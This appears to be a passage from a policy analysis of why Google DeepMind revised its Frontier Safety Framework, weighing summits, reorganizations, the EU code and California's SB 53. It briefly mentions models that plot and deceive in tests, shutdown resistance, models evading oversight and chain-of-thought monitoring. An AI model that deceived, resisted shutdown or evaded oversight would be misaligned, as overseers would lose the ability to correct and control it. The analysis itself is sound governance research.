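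Each additional reorganization can cover up to 90 more days, or 8 percent of the period. Someone who counted ten well-spaced reorganizations would have 82 percent of the period covered and could link almost any revision to one of them.

The 68 and 40 percent figures are rough because Google does not choose its publication dates at random and is unlikely to publish two versions in the same month. This does not change the expected number of matches. The calculation also cannot rule out a slow effect, such as a new manager whose ideas take a year to reach the text.

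The same test gives a different result for summits. Governments held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The weeks before them cover 28 days, less than 3 percent of the total. There were two matches in those weeks. Random dates would produce about 0.1 on average, and would produce two or more about 0.4 percent of the time.

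That figure overstates the evidence because the one-week limit is fitted to dates that were already known. With a 30-day limit, the chance of two or more matches is about 6 percent. These matches are still much less likely to be luck than the matches with reorganizations.

### Version 1.0 and the Seoul summit

Pichai's memo probably did not prompt version 1.0, even though it came only 29 days earlier. More than 30 people worked on the text, which would be hard to organize in a month. The underlying research was also older. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the laboratory had been working on early warning systems for more than a year, so the work began around the time of the 2023 merger or earlier.

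The memo had a different purpose, too. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024) attributes the changes to Google's ambition to become a major force in AI.

The formation of the AI Safety and Alignment organization is more likely to have led to the framework. Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google had "invested significantly" in the organization's Frontier Safety Team. But they also described refining the framework as part of the team's remit, so Google may have built up the team because it had decided to write a framework. Google has not published the date of the first draft, which would help settle this.

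Governments had been asking for such documents since 2023. In September of that year, a British minister asked the laboratory to describe its approach to seven areas of AI safety, and Google DeepMind (2023) published its answers before Britain's Bletchley summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the companies' responses in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The British government also published its own description of good safety processes, including "responsible capability scaling", a term Dragan and colleagues later used for the approach that version 1.0 follows.

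Google published safety documents shortly before three summits in a row. Albergotti wrote that Google DeepMind would discuss version 1.0 of the framework at the Seoul summit the following week. Three days after releasing that version, Google DeepMind (2024) published a post about how summits could lead to a common global approach to frontier safety.

At Seoul, Google and 15 other organizations made the promises listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to:

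- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if they could not do so
- assign responsibility for this work inside the company
- explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France

Version 1.0 meets the first promise reasonably well, since it has thresholds and reasons for choosing them. It only partly meets the second, because Google had not yet matched protections to thresholds. It does not name anyone responsible for decisions.

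Google did not have to publish a framework before Seoul, because the companies had until the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made an exception for developers that had already published one. But having a finished document at Seoul was useful to Google, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. A forum post from the time, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed the hope that Google had rushed the document out for the summit and would soon share something stronger. That was a guess, but it would explain why Google published a framework it did not expect to implement fully until early 2025.

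The summit therefore best explains the date of version 1.0, and the laboratory's earlier research best explains its content. The new safety organization probably made the document easier to produce.

### Version 2.0 and the Paris summit

Google had announced the main change in version 2.0 before it moved the Gemini app team. In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google would continue "calibrating specific mitigations to CCLs", and the recommended security levels in version 2.0 do that. They also gave Google's target of early 2025 for full implementation in the same post, five months before the transfer.

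The transfer also had little to do with severe risks. AI News' *Google announces restructuring to accelerate AI initiatives* (2024) described it as part of an effort to speed up the company's AI work. The transfer gave Hassabis responsibility for a consumer product, so he may have had more reason to want flexible rules. Google softened its language on pausing in version 2.0, but no public evidence connects that change to the transfer, and mostly the same people developed both versions.

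Google DeepMind attributed version 2.0 to what it had learned from outside experts and from using the framework on models such as Gemini 2.0. In an interview for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, pointed to models that gain ability by doing more computing while they answer, and to AI agents that use tools and take on tasks. He said safety tests and mitigations had to change with them.

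Google did not say why it removed the two fixed testing intervals, which depended on how much further it had trained a model, but Lue's explanation could account for the change. Suppose developers let an existing model think for an hour instead of a minute, and it can then plan a cyberattack that it couldn't plan before. Neither interval would have triggered a new test, because the model had no further training. Still, Google could have added a third trigger instead of replacing both intervals with "regularly".

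The new models may also have influenced the section on deceptive alignment. Helen King told Semafor that reasoning models may give more insight into how AI works, and compared them to students who have to explain their thinking in an exam. Google's proposed safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, is practical only for models that write out their reasoning.

The Paris summit better explains the date of version 2.0. The summit was the deadline set in Seoul, and Google published the new version six days before it opened. In the announcement, Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments "an important step" and said it hoped the new version would contribute to further progress. Some of the changes also fit the commitments, such as matching security levels to thresholds and naming councils that could approve Google's response to a warning.

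Other companies faced the same deadline, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others also published safety frameworks. The commitments can explain many of these frameworks, but Google's internal changes cannot.

But the commitments do not explain every change in version 2.0. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all "in the extreme" case where they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Google moved away from that promise when it changed "would" to "may" in its provision on pausing. The companies had also agreed to publicly explain changes to their approaches, but Google did not explain this one. A company revising its framework only to satisfy the commitments would have had no reason to weaken this provision.

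Legislation is a weak explanation for version 2.0. Albergotti had called version 1.0 the first framework that might make it possible to comply with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to evaluate models' dangers before training them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so Google no longer had to prepare for that law when it published the longer version 2.0 four months later.

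Google also revised its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, dropping its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. This did not require any change to the framework, because the old list restricted what Google itself would build or sell, while the framework concerns what a model could do if someone misused it or if it escaped human control.

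The shared date probably reflects a single publication schedule before the Paris summit. There is no evidence that Google released the framework to soften the news about weapons. The framework and the AI Principles may not have been closely coordinated, since Google described version 2.0 as consistent with the principles but had to correct the document's link to them six weeks later.

### Version 3.0 and the European code

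The European Union's code of practice is the clearest outside influence on any version of the framework. Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The EU published the code in July 2025, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced on 30 July that the company would sign it. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

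METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. Several expressions in the sample appear in version 3.0 of Google's framework but not in version 2.0, which makes the influence easier to see.

| Subject | METR's sample | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for such documents | "Safety and Security Framework" | "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" | "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks" |
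| Manipulation | One of four risks to assess for every model | Absent | New CCL |
| Risks covered | "Systemic risks" | "Severe risks" | Both terms |
| Watching models after release | "Post-market monitoring" | "Post-deployment review" | "Post-market monitoring" |
| When to reassess the framework | At least yearly, or after changes that could undermine its adequacy or the developer's adherence | "Periodically" | At least yearly, or sooner if its adequacy or Google's adherence has been "materially undermined" |

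There are other signs in the wording of version 3.0 and its announcement. Version 2.0 referred to the "powerful capabilities of foundation models", which version 3.0 changed to the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". The AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities" to decide which models pose a systemic risk. METR's sample defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and Flynn and colleagues used the same three verbs, in the same order, when they announced version 3.0.

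So many shared phrases suggest that the drafters consulted the European rules. It is harder to tell how much the rules changed what Google does. Companies commented on the code while officials and outside experts were drafting it, and some of its ideas came from frameworks that developers had already published. Google may therefore have adopted European terms for things it already did.

The manipulation CCL is the best evidence that the code changed more than the framework's vocabulary, because it added a new risk area. The code also helps to explain why Google added this risk in the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion. OpenAI could deal with manipulation in the separate document for legal obligations that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* mentions, while Google had only its framework.

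The code may even have encouraged one of Google's loosened provisions. METR's sample requires strong security only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that thieves gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they can get for free. In version 3.0, Google allowed itself to adjust its security recommendations when similar models were publicly available with weaker security. This wording is broader because it also covers models that people can use online but cannot download. A thief could still gain a lot by stealing such a model's weights and then removing its safeguards.

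Explaining version 3.0 for Google, Flynn and colleagues cited lessons learned and continuing work with experts in industry, academia and government, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted their description of the approach as "scientific and evidence-based". This account fits the new CBRN threshold best, because Google had seen how the old one classified Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. But Google also had a practical interest in a standard that its next model would not reach, and either motive would have led to the same text.

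New model capabilities are a weaker explanation for the revision. Axios noted that some recent models had shown an ability to plot and deceive in tests, and linked this to the focus on shutdown resistance in Google's announcement. But the revision weakened the misalignment section, which should have become stronger if such tests had driven the change.

Neither the code nor experience explains why Google deleted the last sentence about pausing development. There is also no reason to attribute the deletion to a reorganization, because the nearest earlier one with a known date happened almost a year before and moved a product team.

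### Version 3.1 and California's law

Google published version 3.1 about three and a half months after California's SB 53 took effect. Under this law, large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it at least once a year, update it as appropriate, and publish a justification within 30 days after any material change. The framework must describe, among other things:

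- the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- internal governance practices
- how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it decides when it has substantially modified a model
- how it manages catastrophic risks from using models internally, including models that get around oversight

Several changes in version 3.1 match this list. Google DeepMind added a governance section, a passage on responding to and reporting incidents, and the term "substantial modification" for updates that may need another full assessment. It also extended its internal-use rules to models that might evade oversight. It now promises to review the framework every year rather than update it, which is a weaker commitment but closer to the law.

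METR's sample changed in a similar way. METR first based it on the European code and common industry practice, then added SB 53 as a source in a revision dated 18 November 2025. The revision also added sections for a change log and for reports on the risks of internal use. In version 3.1, Google also added its first change log, which lists the changes but gives reasons for few of them.

A footnote in version 3.1 links to Anthropic's page about its SB 53 compliance framework, which is direct evidence that Google's drafters had the law in mind. The same footnote in version 3.0 linked to Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy. The GovAI researcher also wrote that the clearer process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

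European rules influenced version 3.1 too. METR quotes EU guidelines that treat all later development from the same large training run as part of one model's life cycle, and Google's new glossary defines a model similarly. Google also began to consider models' "propensities, and affordances" (how they tend to behave and what their setting lets them do), and METR's sample uses both terms. However, Google replaced "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk", perhaps because it now wanted wording that suited more than one law.

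The main weakness of this account is the timing, since a company revising its framework to comply with SB 53 should have finished by 1 January 2026. Google may have thought that version 3.0 already met the law's requirements and used version 3.1 to make this clearer. That would fit the lack of a press release, since a company has little reason to promote an edit made for legal reasons.

Google's two most important changes, security level 2+ and the TCLs, go beyond the parts of the law that match version 3.1. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but does not prescribe a level of security. Growing concern about insiders and capable criminal groups better explains level 2+.

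SB 53 may have contributed to the TCL for CBRN weapons. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If Google reserves "severe" for attacks that would kill thousands, a model that could help someone kill 100 people would fall outside the CCL but within the law's definition, and a lower tier would close that gap. This is conjecture, because Google has not defined "significant" or "severe" by a number.

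A reorganization is an even weaker explanation for version 3.1 than for version 3.0. The last dated move had happened 18 months earlier, and the changes of August 2026 had not happened yet. Google may have been planning those changes in April, but version 3.1 assigns no new task to global affairs.

### Whether the framework's demands led to the 2026 reorganization

The framework could instead have influenced the organization. Version 3.1 and the laws behind it created more work for lawyers and policy staff, such as deciding which incidents to report and which changes to justify. Global affairs handles legal matters, and its president had announced that Google would sign the European code. The AI responsibility team's move there could have been meant to place staff who test for regulated risks alongside those who answer to regulators.

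The dates are weak evidence for this idea. New versions have appeared every 233 days on average, so a random date has about a 60 percent chance (140 / 233) of falling within 140 days after a new version. The team's transfer would probably have come fairly soon after some version even if the two were unrelated.

Google's public explanation for the transfer did not mention the framework or any law. Companies do not always give all their reasons, so regulatory work is still a plausible motive. However, it does not explain the change at the head of the laboratory, for which competition is the best-documented reason.
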